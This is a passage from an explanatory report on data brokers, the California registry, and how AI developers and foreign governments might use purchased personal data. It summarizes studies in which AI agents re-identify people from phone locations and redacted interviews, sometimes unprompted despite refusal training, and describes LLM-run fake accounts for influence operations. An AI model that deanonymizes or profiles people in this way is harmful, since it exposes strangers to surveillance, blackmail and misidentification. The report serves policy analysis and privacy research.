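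A mistaken yes is probably more likely to come to light than a mistaken no. The seven brokers that withdrew a yes had a strong reason to, since EPIC had just listed them as sellers to hostile countries. A broker that wrongly answered no faces no such publicity unless it corrects its answer, which could also lead to a federal investigation. So the 33 may include several mistaken yeses, while some of the other 530 or so brokers may have made sales that nobody has noticed.

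From 2028, brokers must hire an outside auditor every three years, and CalPrivacy proposed rules for these audits in November 2026 (Appel, 2026, *California privacy agency proposes independent audits for data brokers*). But the law directs the auditors to check whether brokers delete data when consumers ask, not whether they reported their buyers correctly.

### Brokers outside the registry

Some brokers never register. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?*, written with the EFF, combined the registries of California, Vermont, Texas and Oregon in April 2025 and found 750 broker groups, 291 of which had not registered in California. Some of the 291 may not have broken the law, because state definitions differ and some companies may hold no data on Californians or may have left the business. The analysis could not count brokers that had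 never registered in any of the four states.

Michael Macko, CalPrivacy's head of enforcement, told the agency's board in May that he was "not convinced" the registry included every company that belonged in it, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Ratchets Up Probes Into Data Brokers* (2026).

CalPrivacy has brought more than a dozen cases against unregistered brokers, some of them well known. S&P Global, the ratings and financial data company, agreed to pay $62,600, according to Loeb & Loeb's *CPPA Acts to Enforce Against Data Brokers Failure to Register* (2026). In August, Cybba, a Boston company that sells geolocation and browsing data for advertising, had to pay $52,400 for missing the 2025 registration deadline (CalPrivacy, 2026). In September, SalesIntel Research, which offers more than 200 million professional contacts, had to pay $36,400 (CalPrivacy, 2026).

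LocateSmarter, an Iowa broker, received a larger fine of $116,490. *California Data Broker Developments*, a summary of these cases by the law firm Rutan & Tucker, attributes $79,890 of it to the company's demand for partial Social Security numbers from people who wanted to opt out. That leaves $36,600 for the failure to register on time.

Such fines might worry a small broker, but they are minor for a company the size of S&P Global. By comparison, CalPrivacy's *Enforcement Advisory Targets Incorrect Information in Data Broker Registration* (2026) notes that General Motors agreed to a $12.75 million penalty in California over its sharing of drivers' data. A broker with a profitable foreign customer to hide could easily afford the fine for registering late.

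### What AI developers are known to have bought

The public record of AI developers' purchases barely overlaps with the registry. Francis explains that California's definition of a data broker leaves out information that people knowingly give a company. Under that definition, Reddit's sale of its users' posts to Google would not make it a broker. A company can therefore sell its own users' messages, photos or recordings to an AI developer without reporting the sale to the registry.

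The registry identifies the sellers but not the developers that bought from them. The brokers' answers are good evidence that some AI companies buy personal data from brokers, because a broker gains little by claiming a customer it does not have. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports unconfirmed allegations that leading AI labs are among the buyers, but the brokers' answers neither confirm nor refute them.

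How the buyers use the data is also unknown, because brokers would give the same answer on the form for very different kinds of purchases. The companies in the table of nine sell different things, which suggest different uses. Forum and social media posts could help train a language model, or a chatbot could search them when it answers a question. A developer might use MaxMind's data on internet addresses to block fraudulent accounts, without putting it into a model. Sales leads could help the developer's own marketing team.

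Some brokers, such as LexisNexis, openly advertise to AI developers, but the advertisements don't show what developers have bought. Stanford HAI's *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data* (2026), which studied the registry, calls brokers' influence on AI development unclear because the companies that build the most advanced models disclose so little about how they make them. No rule requires AI developers to disclose in detail what they buy from brokers, so a broker's yes-or-no answer to the State of California is often the only public evidence of a purchase.

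## Does purchased personal data make an AI model more capable?

The best-known claim that purchased personal data makes AI models more capable comes from the US government. In *Executive Order 14117* (2024), which the bulk data rule carries out, President Biden warned that hostile countries can use bulk datasets "to fuel the creation and refinement of AI and other advanced technologies." He said this would make them better at exploiting the same data, but he gave no example of a model built or refined this way.

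In this claim, Biden was describing AI that analyzes people, not chatbots or coding assistants. There is good evidence that personal data improves models that analyze people, but little reason to expect it to improve general language models, except for the written text that a few brokers sell.

### General language models

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, so its developers want enormous amounts of varied writing and code. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, gives the size of the December 2024 archive as 400 terabytes and lists DeepSeek and OpenAI among Common Crawl's users.

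Personal data gets into training text because people's details are on the web. One web archive held about 12,000 working passwords and access keys. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a popular dataset scraped from the web, found that personal data can remain even when a dataset's makers intend to remove it. Outsiders cannot work out what share of a leading model's training text is personal, because developers disclose too little. The share would also depend on whether text such as a signed blog post counts as personal data.

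Privacy researchers treat such data as something to remove from training text. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found that models of all sizes repeat personal information from their training data, and introduced detectors to help developers remove it. But finding personal information in a model's output does not show whether training on it made the model better or worse.

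A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with brokered records and one without, and compare their scores in reasoning, coding and science. Without such a test, the best guide is how these models learn. A broker's record might contain a name, a street address and a phone number. Nothing in the name or address determines the phone number, so a model can only get it right by memorizing it. Knowing one person's number doesn't help the model predict another's or complete a proof. Computer code and mathematical arguments are more useful because the same patterns recur in thousands of other programs and proofs. Some fields in a broker's record do follow patterns, and an address can help predict income, but learning this only makes a model better at guessing things about people.

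Brokers' files are also small compared with the data used in this training. A file with 400 characters on each of 1.5 million people would hold about 600 megabytes of text. The web archive is more than 600,000 times as large, though developers discard most of it.

Some brokers, however, sell text, such as Socialgist, which deals in posts from online forums. Training on such posts can improve a general model, which is presumably why Google pays Reddit for its users' posts. But the developer wants the writing, and could probably remove the authors' names with little loss. So posts bought from a broker may well make a general model more capable, though profiles probably don't.

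### Models that predict what people do

Web text is a poor substitute for records of behavior. In *MoveFM-R*, a project on predicting people's movements, Meng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) write that language models alone often produce trips that sound plausible but are physically impossible. They add that movement data is far scarcer than web text because of privacy concerns and the cost of collecting it. Location data bought from a broker could ease this shortage.

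Developers train a model of behavior much as they train a language model, with events in place of words. Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *TREASURE*, explain how researchers at Visa did this with card payments:

1. The raw log lists payments in the order they arrive, with many cards mixed together. The researchers group the payments by card and put each card's payments in order of time. One card's history might then read $13.24 at merchant C, $101.57 at merchant A and $15.12 at merchant C again.
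2. They separate the facts that stay the same for a card, such as the bank that issued it, from those that change with each payment, such as the merchant and the amount.
3. They turn everything into numbers. Each merchant gets an index number, for example.
4. The model reads a card's history up to a certain payment and learns to predict the next one, including the merchant and the amount.

A model can learn from payment histories without human labels by predicting each payment from the ones before it. This makes long histories valuable even when they contain nothing remarkable.

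The same method works for movements. *Breaking Data Silos* (2025) describes a common format that divides the map into squares 500 meters wide and the day into half-hours, so a phone's day becomes up to 48 entries. Training then raises the probability the model assigns to each place a person went, given the earlier places and times.

Medical records can be modeled similarly. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) presents the Comet models from Epic, whose software hospitals use for patient records. Each diagnosis, prescription, test result and stretch of elapsed time becomes one or more tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts. To estimate a patient's risk of an event such as a heart attack, the model generates many possible continuations of the record. If 12 of 60 include a heart attack, the estimated risk is 20%.

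Epic has since built a larger version, which *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) compares with a predecessor. In *Plan-to-Synthesis*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used records from Veraset, which sells data on the places phones visit, to train a model that generates realistic city movements. The table shows one main result from each study.

| Study | Training records | Source of the records | Task | Baseline | New model |
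|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | About 6 billion payments sampled from 30 million cardholders | First-party (Visa's own network) | Detecting abnormal payments | Visa's current system | 111% better |
| Waxler and colleagues | 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients | First-party (health systems pooled their own records) | Predicting a return to hospital within 30 days | 0.717 | 0.770 |
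| Nagarathnam and colleagues | An expanded set from the same pool, including children | First-party (the same pool) | Predicting a return to hospital within 30 days | 0.719 | 0.799 |
| Wang and colleagues | Phone visits in four US cities | Commercial (Veraset, through the data platform Dewey Data) | Imitating how people in Chicago return to places | 0.0073 | 0.0020 |

Each hospital score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who returned above a random one who didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The Chicago scores measure the distance between generated and real behavior, so lower is better, and their baseline is the best of the earlier methods the team tested.

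Visa's figure needs careful reading because it is a ratio on an internal measure that the company keeps secret, and because much of the gain did not depend on building a general model of payments. A model trained on the same records only to detect abnormal payments was already 96% better than the current system. When the researchers replaced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the gain fell to about 40%. So a buyer with good records but poor engineering would get much less out of them.

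The model also predicted the exact merchant of a person's next payment 14% of the time, in a network with more than 150 million merchants. When Visa's researchers used the model's numerical summaries of cardholders and merchants to recommend merchants, the results were on average 104% better than with summaries trained specifically for that task.

The medical results are more uneven. Waxler and colleagues compared Comet with the best model they had trained for each of 78 tasks, and Comet matched or beat that model on most of them. But it lost on every diagnosis task for patients with high cholesterol, and the researchers could not explain why. For predicting six diseases in people who did not yet have them, it won on only one by the ranking measure in the table, but on all six by a measure better suited to rare events.

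### What more people's data adds

Yeh and colleagues trained their model on samples from more and more cardholders, and its performance kept rising. Making the model larger also helped, but those gains leveled off.

*Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) went further, using first-party data from the Chinese payment app Alipay. The researchers work at Ant Group, which runs Alipay, and at Zhejiang University. Their model reads a user's past activity and learns to pick out the written description of what that person did later from descriptions of other users. They tested it on tasks such as advertising and risk control. When they increased the number of users from 10 million to 100 million, most of the improvement came by about 30 million. When they lengthened each user's history from 30 days to 120, most of the improvement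 came by 60 days. Making the model eight times larger kept reducing its training error, but its accuracy stopped improving about halfway, at 200 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The proposed explanation is that people follow routines. Someone who buys the same lunch and pays the same bills every month generates many records but little new information.

The two results may be consistent, since Visa's sample stopped at 30 million cardholders, about where Alipay's gains began to flatten. Visa's researchers extrapolated their upward trend to a far larger dataset. The Alipay result is a reason to doubt this, although card payments and app activity may behave differently.

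Still, Dou and colleagues found a way to get more from additional users. They compressed each history into a short series of codes, which removed much of the repetition, and trained the same kind of model on the codes. Beyond about 12 million users or 64 days, this worked better than training on the raw text, and the advantage grew with more data. The value of a large file therefore depends on how well the buyer can process it.

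Epic's work suggests the same. The new model did better than its predecessor even though it processed 56% fewer tokens during training. It was four times larger, used 2.2 times as much computing, and trained on richer records that added blood pressure, doses and deaths. The team reported that the most efficient amount of training was about 75 tokens per parameter, down from roughly 1,000 for the earlier models, and credited better training methods for part of the change. Gains on some tasks were modest. Predictions of new cases of five diseases in adults improved by at most 1.9%, and those for asthma got 1.7% worse.

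A developer with little computing power may need more records relative to the size of its model. Brüel Gabrielsson (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, ran about 600 training experiments on searches, views, clicks and purchases from an anonymized retail dataset. His description of the dataset doesn't name a supplier, so the data could be first-party or licensed. At the smallest computing budget, the best choice was a small model trained on about 340 events per parameter. At a budget 10,000 times larger, the best ratio was about 36, closer to the usual ratio for text.

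All of these models took little computation to train compared with leading language models. Epic's new model took about 3 × 10²² calculations. The 2023 US executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, over 3,000 times as many. A company cut off from the most advanced chips could probably still train a good model of human behavior if it had the records.

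### Could a broker supply the records?

Of these studies, only Wang and colleagues' is known to have used a commercial location company's data. They got it through Dewey Data, which gives academics access to commercial datasets. Visa, Epic's hospitals and Ant already had records from serving their own customers and patients, so their results show what such data can do but don't show that anyone could buy it.

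A suitable file has to follow the same person over time. The lists of military personnel that the Duke team bought have only one record per person, so they contain no sequence of events to learn from. A developer could still use them to train a simpler model that guesses one trait from the others, such as credit rating from home value and marital status, but the model would also learn the files' errors.

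Location files are much closer to what is needed, because the advertising identifier ties one phone's records together. The free sample that German journalists received covered 11 million phones for two months, with about five locations per phone per day. Alipay's users had a median of about six events a day, and Ant's gains flattened at around 30 million users and 60 days. The sample therefore matched the length of history that Ant found useful and nearly matched the daily events, with about a third as many people. The comparison is rough, because a location reveals less about a person than a payment does and the useful amount of data may be different, but it suggests that brokers can supply enough.

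A buyer may not need full coverage of every city either. Wang and colleagues trained one model on Chicago, Boston, New York and Pittsburgh and then adapted it to Dallas. With only a small share of the Dallas data, the adapted model did substantially better on several measures than one trained from scratch, though its advantage shrank as they added more data. The model generates artificial visits that resemble the real ones in aggregate, mainly for city planning and transport, and does not forecast where any particular person will go. An army might want to know how a city's people normally move, but that is a different use from following an individual.

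Plentiful data on domestic users may not replace American records. Alipay's data largely describes how people in China live and spend, so a model trained on it may predict Americans' behavior poorly.

### Faces, voices and genomes

A face recognition model learns to give similar numerical codes to photographs of the same person and different codes to photographs of different people. It therefore needs photographs of a great many people, with several of each person in different light and at different ages. For this kind of model, large collections of personal data are the main training material.

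Western photographs did help Chinese companies at one stage. In 2016, Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, a research dataset of about 10 million photographs of roughly 100,000 people, which it had collected from the web without asking them. Researchers at SenseTime and Megvii, two Chinese face recognition companies, were among those who used it. Microsoft withdrew the dataset in 2019 but could not recall the copies. The companies got the photographs without a broker because Microsoft had offered them to researchers for free.

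Models that recognize voices likewise need many speakers. Training a model to predict disease from DNA also requires the health records of the people whose genomes are used, because a DNA sequence alone does not show which diseases its owner went on to develop. UK Biobank, for example, holds both genomes and health records for about half a million British volunteers and gives approved researchers access.

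The files the Duke team bought contained no photographs, recordings or DNA. Biden's order described another way for foreign companies to get health and genomic data, through partnerships with US healthcare providers and research institutions. A broker's list of people with a certain illness could complement genomes obtained that way, but only if the buyer could match the people on the list to their genomes.

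### Recordings of people at work

AI agents that operate software can learn from recordings of people doing the same job. Each recording pairs what was on the screen with what the person did next, such as clicking a button or typing a formula. As with payment histories, the model learns to predict the next event, but here the developer wants the agent to do the task itself.

Records of people's work may be the kind of personal data most likely to make AI better at general work. An agent that has seen thousands of accountants correct a spreadsheet could learn something useful about the task, whoever the accountants were. Brüel Gabrielsson lists workforce activity among the records companies now use to train models of behavior.

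The products brokers are known to sell are poorly suited to this. A browsing record shows which pages someone opened and when, but not what the person typed or how the work turned out. Employers and software companies are better placed to have such recordings, and data vendors can pay people to make them. An employer that sold recordings of its own staff would be making a first-party sale, which California's broker registry would probably not show.

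### Do commercial models spread the ability to target people?

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organization, and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal see a danger in the personal data that commercial models have already been trained on. They argue that US policy has concentrated on whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and has neglected AI's existing military use in surveillance and target selection.

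They write that developers train commercial models on personal data scraped from the web or bought from brokers. The same data would help an army identify people to watch or attack. A model retains some of its training data, and an attacker can extract it by sending the model questions, without having the model's files. Attempts to make a model forget someone can even make that person's data easier to reconstruct. Restricting the sale of data but not of models therefore leaves a loophole. They recommend that governments treat the use of personal data to train commercial models as a security risk, and that limits on the flow of personal data also cover models trained on it.

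The evidence only partly supports the first step of their argument. Web-scraped training data contains personal information, but they support the claim that developers also buy from brokers only by citing earlier publications. California's registry has since confirmed that some brokers sell data to developers of generative AI, but not that the developers trained models on it.

Personal data can also be extracted from language models. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) prompted models with generic text and checked the email addresses they produced against the training data. Among four models that differed only in size, the smallest, with 70 million parameters, produced one real address per run. The others produced 6, 88 and 263, and the model that produced 263 had 1.4 billion parameters. Today's leading models are far larger and may have memorized more, though their developers try to stop them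 from revealing it.

But extraction is a poor way to get data that is already for sale. At the 20 cents a record that one broker charged the Duke team, 263 people's email addresses would cost about $53, and the buyer would also get their names and home addresses. The buyer could also choose a group to target, such as active-duty soldiers, while generic prompts produce whatever the model has memorized. An adversary would have more reason to extract data that brokers don't sell, such as private messages or medical notes, if a developer had trained a model on them.

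The paper's examples of targeting raise a different difficulty. Three Israeli systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, relied on personal data, but the authors acknowledge that none was a foundation model. In another example, someone connected smart glasses to a commercial face search service, which found web pages about a stranger. A language model then worked out the stranger's name and job from those pages. The model received the personal data while it was being used, so it did not need to have learned anything about the stranger in training. Removing personal data from its training text would probably not have prevented the identification.

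Khlaaf and colleagues also note that models built for a narrow military purpose do better at their task than general models. This fits the results from payments, movements and medicine, where developers got their gains by training on the records the task required. Khlaaf and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for specialized models than for the commercial chatbots that concern them most.

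It is strongest when someone transfers a specialized model. Visa's researchers say one advantage of their model is that other applications can use its summaries of cardholders without access to the raw transactions. A foreign buyer of a similar model, trained on Americans' locations or purchases, could get much of the data's predictive value without receiving anyone's records. A law that restricted only the sale of records would not prevent this.

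## What can AI do with purchased data about people?

A model that predicts behavior is trained on the records of millions of people. A buyer who already has a trained model can use it to analyze purchased records directly, for example to find out who owns a particular phone or which of 5,000 officers are in debt.

The two uses need different data. Training requires many histories from people like those the developer wants to model, but their identities hardly matter. An analyst may need only one person's records, but they have to be the right person's and recent enough to act on. Errors matter less to the analyst. According to Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), an investigation of a surveillance product by a Toronto research group, a location file that is 90% wrong can still be used to follow someone if that person's device is in it.

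### Matching records that share no identifier

Older analysis software links records that share an identifier, such as a name or telephone number, as Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains. The US immigration agency ICE has used one such tool, made by the software company Palantir, to connect people across government and commercial databases. In brokers' location files, the advertising identifier links the records. This matching is fast and exact, but both datasets must contain the same field, and someone must first sort any free text into fields.

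A language model can compare records that have no field in common. Suppose a pseudonymous forum user mentions a childhood in Leeds and a quarrel with a microscope supplier, and a professional profile lists a school in Leeds and a job in a microscopy laboratory. The model can pick these facts out of ordinary sentences, find the profiles closest in meaning, and judge whether the overlap is a coincidence. If the forum user never uses capital letters and the profile's owner has published a blog without them, the writing style is a further clue.

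An analyst can also search by trait instead of by name. Just Security gives the example of asking a model who in a dataset is likely to join a protest. The answers can be wrong, and the analyst may trust them too much.

### Two files without names

Location data is the simplest example, because home and workplace together identify most people. Suppose a city has 20,000 workers, spread evenly over 200 residential blocks and 400 workplace blocks. A buyer has two files, one of phone locations and one from a lender, and neither contains names.

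| | Phone location file | Lender's file |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Phone A17 | Customer 5508 |
| Home | Block 31, from its position at night | Block 31 |
| Workplace | Block 212, from its position on weekdays | Block 212 |
| Other contents | Two visits to an addiction clinic | $40,000 in overdue loans |

A hundred workers live in block 31 and 50 work in block 212, so neither fact alone is enough to identify someone. But if people's homes had no bearing on where they worked, the chance that any given other worker shared both blocks would be 1 in 200 times 1 in 400, or 1 in 80,000. Among the other 19,999 workers, the expected number who share both is 0.25, and about 78% of workers would be the only one with their pair of blocks.

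Phone A17 therefore probably belongs to customer 5508, who would then have both an addiction and a large debt. Neither file alone showed this combination, which would be very useful to an intelligence officer looking for someone to recruit. The joined record still has no name, but any source that lists a name with that home and workplace would link the name to everything in both files.

Real commutes are less evenly spread, because neighbors often work for the same employer, but brokers' coordinates are also much finer than a city block. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) tested data on the movements of 100,000 people in Japan, whose publisher had shifted the coordinates and disguised the dates. The researchers recovered the true geography and calendar and found that many pairs of home and workplace were unique. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed in 2013 that four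 points in place and time could single out 95% of the people in a dataset of 1.5 million phones.

An ordinary database can join the two files above, because both list home and workplace. A language model becomes useful when the second source is text, or when the buyer wants a name that appears only on the web.

### How often language models find the right person

Finding the name used to take skilled work. In a 2007 study, John Krumm tried to name 172 drivers from two weeks of GPS records. He inferred their home addresses, looked them up in an online directory, and correctly named about 5% of the drivers. Newer experiments give the task to agents, which are language models that can search the web and follow up on what they find without human guidance.

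Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tested the situation closest to that of a broker's customer. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and generated three weeks of artificial phone locations around each one's real home and workplace, imitating the gaps and errors in a commercial broker's file. Using only these locations and the public web, AI agents gave names for 19 of the volunteers, and 18 were right. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average.

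Other experiments started from text. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published work, which in some cases pointed to one person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) then ran an agent on the interviews of 33 of the scientists and judged that it had named nine correctly and two wrongly.

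Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm those matches, so Lermen and colleagues turned to people whose names they could check. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They gave an agent a summary of each user's posts, with the links and names removed. They also matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against 89,000 forum accounts. Wen and Li (2026) solved the same problem in *AgentDoxx* by writing 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people. They tested 15 set-ups that varied the model, its access to web search and its time to reason.

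Recall is the share of people in the test whom the system correctly named, and precision is the share of its answers that were correct. A system that answers only when its confidence is high can have high precision but low recall.

| Study | People | Material | Recall | Precision | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 | Redacted interviews | 25% linked to published work | Not given | Not given |
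| Lermen and colleagues | 33 | Redacted interviews | 27% | 82% | $1 to $4 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 | Summaries of forum posts | 67% | 90% | $1 to $4 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 987 | LinkedIn profiles to match with forum accounts | 45% | 99% | Not given |
| Thees and colleagues | 43 | Phone locations | 42% | 95% | $2.24 |
| Wen and Li | 822 | Artificial interviews | 47% to 48% in the five best set-ups | 89% to 97% in six set-ups, counting only confident answers | Not given |

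Most of these rates are probably higher than a buyer would achieve with a random group of people. Lermen and colleagues studied forum users who had made it possible to find their real names, and they say such accounts are easier to identify than most. Wen and Li drew their subjects from a Reddit forum where people introduce themselves and answer questions. When they searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%.

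The researchers did not choose the Swiss volunteers for being easy to find. They searched for each of them by hand and concluded that an investigator could name only 25 of the 43. The agents identified 72% of those 25 and gave no name in 14 of the 16 cases where there was too little evidence. But the sample is tiny, the traces were simpler than real ones, and Switzerland has public registers of residents and buildings that other countries may lack.

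Even a model that identifies few people is useful to a buyer if most of the names it gives are right. Wen and Li's set-ups could offer several names for one interview, and in six of the best set-ups only 18% to 45% of all the names were right. Among the names that the model marked as confident, 89% to 97% were right, though this filter also removed some correct names. A buyer can discard most of the mistakes this way without checking any by hand. The remaining mistakes affect strangers, because a wrong name usually belongs to a real person.

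The low cost makes more people worth identifying. The journalists' free sample of German location data covered 12,313 phones that had spent time at or near military sites, according to a letter to the Pentagon from Wyden and other lawmakers. At Thees and colleagues' price, trying to name every owner would cost about $28,000, and at their pace of four attempts at a time it would take about five weeks. Many attempts would fail, because people who live in barracks or large apartment buildings are hard to single out by address. Still, a foreign intelligence service would have needed a large team to try this by hand.

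Removing names from the data gives little protection. Wen and Li tested 12 AI set-ups on identifying the subjects of interviews. They then masked the names of people, places and organizations in the 143 interviews that at least one set-up had solved, and at least one set-up still identified the subject in 85% of them. Instructing the models to protect privacy worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75% to 22%. But whoever runs the model decides whether to include that instruction, and a buyer who wants names would leave it out.

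Even if AI models refuse suspicious requests, they may still identify people. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), researchers gave agents a harmless-looking analysis task that did not ask them to identify anyone, and one model still named the right person in 16 of 20 cases. Another model, told to identify the people, succeeded in 19 of 20.

### Do personal details make AI more persuasive?

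A buyer may also want to change what people think or do. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether personal details help a model do this, mainly because they compare the personalized message with different baselines.

The best-known large gain in persuasion comes from a 2025 study in which Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In some debates, the model received demographic details about its opponent. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the result as an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuading someone. The corresponding increase in probability is smaller. For example, a 50% chance of persuading someone would rise to about 64%.

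The same paper describes the 81.2% as a gain over a persuader without personal details, but *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes it as a gain over human debaters, as Salvi's team reported. The figure combines the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human with the effect of giving it information about its opponent, so it does not show how much the personal details contributed.

An experiment can isolate the value of personal details only by comparing a personalized message with the best general message the same model can write. *Sensed but Not Told* reports that some large studies made this comparison and found that personal details added little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested three kinds of personalization in political conversations: putting a person's opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, training models partly on personalized conversations,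 and training a second model to pick the most persuasive reply for each person. The paper concluded that persuasiveness depended more on how developers trained and instructed the model than on personalization.

This should lower expectations for brokered data, because the researchers had better information than a broker usually sells. The participants had stated and explained their own opinions on the issue, whereas Gravy Analytics could only guess from a phone's movements that its owner was a "Likely Republican Voter." A good general argument probably works on many kinds of people, and a model can learn what matters to someone by asking them.

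Personalization may still help with other kinds of messages. *Sensed but Not Told* also cites work in which messages matched to people's personalities or values outperformed generic ones, and a weak generic message leaves more room for improvement. Researchers also measure different outcomes. In experiments on charitable giving, changing a chatbot's emotional tone or personality affected how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on whether they donated. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven studies that met its criteria, and their measures ranged from changes in attitude to how often people complied with a request.

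None of these experiments used purchased data, and none tested its most obvious benefit, finding people to persuade. The files the Duke team bought contained soldiers' email addresses and, in some cases, cell phone numbers. An influence operation could send all of these soldiers the same well-written message. Personal details would matter more in fraud, where a false story has to fit the victim's life, and in blackmail, where a threat has to rest on a real secret, but experiments on political opinions provide little evidence about either.

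### What governments are known to have done

In April 2020, before chatbots were common, the US National Intelligence Council predicted that China would combine commercial access to foreigners' data with AI analysis. The council, which prepares assessments for the US intelligence agencies, expected this to let Beijing automate the search for people abroad to target with propaganda or censorship.

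Leaked documents attributed to the Beijing company GoLaxy describe something similar. Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents* makes them available in an archive at Vanderbilt University. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that the 399 pages describe a system that collects social media posts, builds psychological profiles, and uses the Chinese model DeepSeek to run fake accounts suited to each target. The documents include dossiers on about 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 members of Congress. The Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company, which claimed in them to serve China's national security.

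The files are better evidence of GoLaxy's ambitions than of its achievements. GoLaxy denied the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents, which were not yet public (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). In a Salt Lake Tribune essay (2025), the Vanderbilt researchers wrote that GoLaxy's active operations seemed confined to the Indo-Pacific and that it had profiled more than 5,000 accounts belonging to people in Taiwan. Ohlberg's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), a report for the German Marshall Fund, found that GoLaxy's fake accounts were at an early stage and that most Chinese systems of this kind still depended on human operators.

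GoLaxy is also weak evidence about data brokers, because The Record describes data that the company took from social networks and mentions no purchase. A company profiling politicians can learn a great deal from their public posts. Purchased data would add more to profiles of people who post little, such as soldiers and intelligence officers.

Hungary, by contrast, has used purchased data with no known role for language models. Citizen Lab confirmed in April 2026 that Hungarian domestic intelligence had used Webloc, a location tracking product, since at least 2022. Webloc draws on data bought from phone apps and digital advertising. Customers get a constantly updated stream of records from up to 500 million devices, going back as far as three years. El Salvador's police bought it in 2021, and US agencies are also customers. Penlink, which sells Webloc, advertises a companion product called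 Tangles as powered by AI. Tangles searches social media and other websites, but Citizen Lab could not tell whether it also uses data from brokers.

US Central Command did not mention AI either in its April 2026 answers about adversaries' use of commercial location data, and a person with a map can find a base's busiest entrance without AI.

There is no public case yet of a government using a language model to analyze purchased personal data. Such a case would be hard to discover, because a buyer can analyze the data on its own computers, where neither the broker nor an AI company would see what it was doing.

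### Does the risk depend more on the model or on the data?

Much of this requires a capable model. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles with forum accounts, language models found 45% of the people at 99% precision. On the same people, an older statistical method found 0.1%, and software that only looked for the most similar account found 4.4%. Most of the gain came from having a model compare the most likely candidates and reason about them.

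Buyers no longer need the best model. Wen and Li's five strongest set-ups scored within 1.3 percentage points of one another, and two of them used Chinese models that anyone can download, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Some set-ups took six times as long as others to get about the same result.

Above that level, the available data limits the results. When a search turned up the right person, Wen and Li's models identified that person 91% of the time. But the best set-up turned up the right person in only 53% of the interviews, so better reasoning would probably help little without better search. Lermen and colleagues also found that the data limited the results when they split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. In Switzerland,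 the agents did best with volunteers who appeared in a public register of residents.

Models learn some personal information in training. Without web access, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash used that knowledge to identify between 15% and 28% of Wen and Li's subjects. Those subjects had a public presence. A model is much less likely to have learned where an ordinary soldier sleeps, so a buyer who wants that information depends on the purchased file.

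The risk therefore depends more on the buyer's data than on the model, as long as the model is about as good as those now free to download. A buyer with such a model doesn't need frontier chips or a training run. The largest downloadable models need expensive servers, but a buyer can rent them. Thees and colleagues used a commercial Anthropic model, but they expect that smaller models, with 30 to 65 billion parameters, could plausibly do parts of the work on ordinary hardware. They have not tested this. Running a model this way would make each attempt cheaper and leave no record with an AI company that might notice the misuse.

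## Why do export controls and data localization not stop the purchases?

A buyer who can download a capable model and rent a few servers does not need the equipment that US export controls are meant to withhold. The controls also do not cover the personal records being bought. Data localization laws do cover such records, but they mainly govern where a company keeps its own copy, and brokers usually get their copies from other sources.

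### What US export controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology need an export license. In AI, it focuses mainly on computing power.

Exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to China or, as BIS reminded them in May, to a Chinese company's data center in another country (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). In January, BIS (2026) began reviewing sales of some chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case, with conditions such as independent testing in the United States. Beijing then discouraged its labs from buying the H200, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), an essay that opposes such controls. The controls on chipmaking tools have more gaps, because many of them apply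 only to certain Chinese chipmakers.

Chinese companies have also rented chips in other companies' data centers. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license if they know a data center will use the chips to supply significant computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The same rule requires licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

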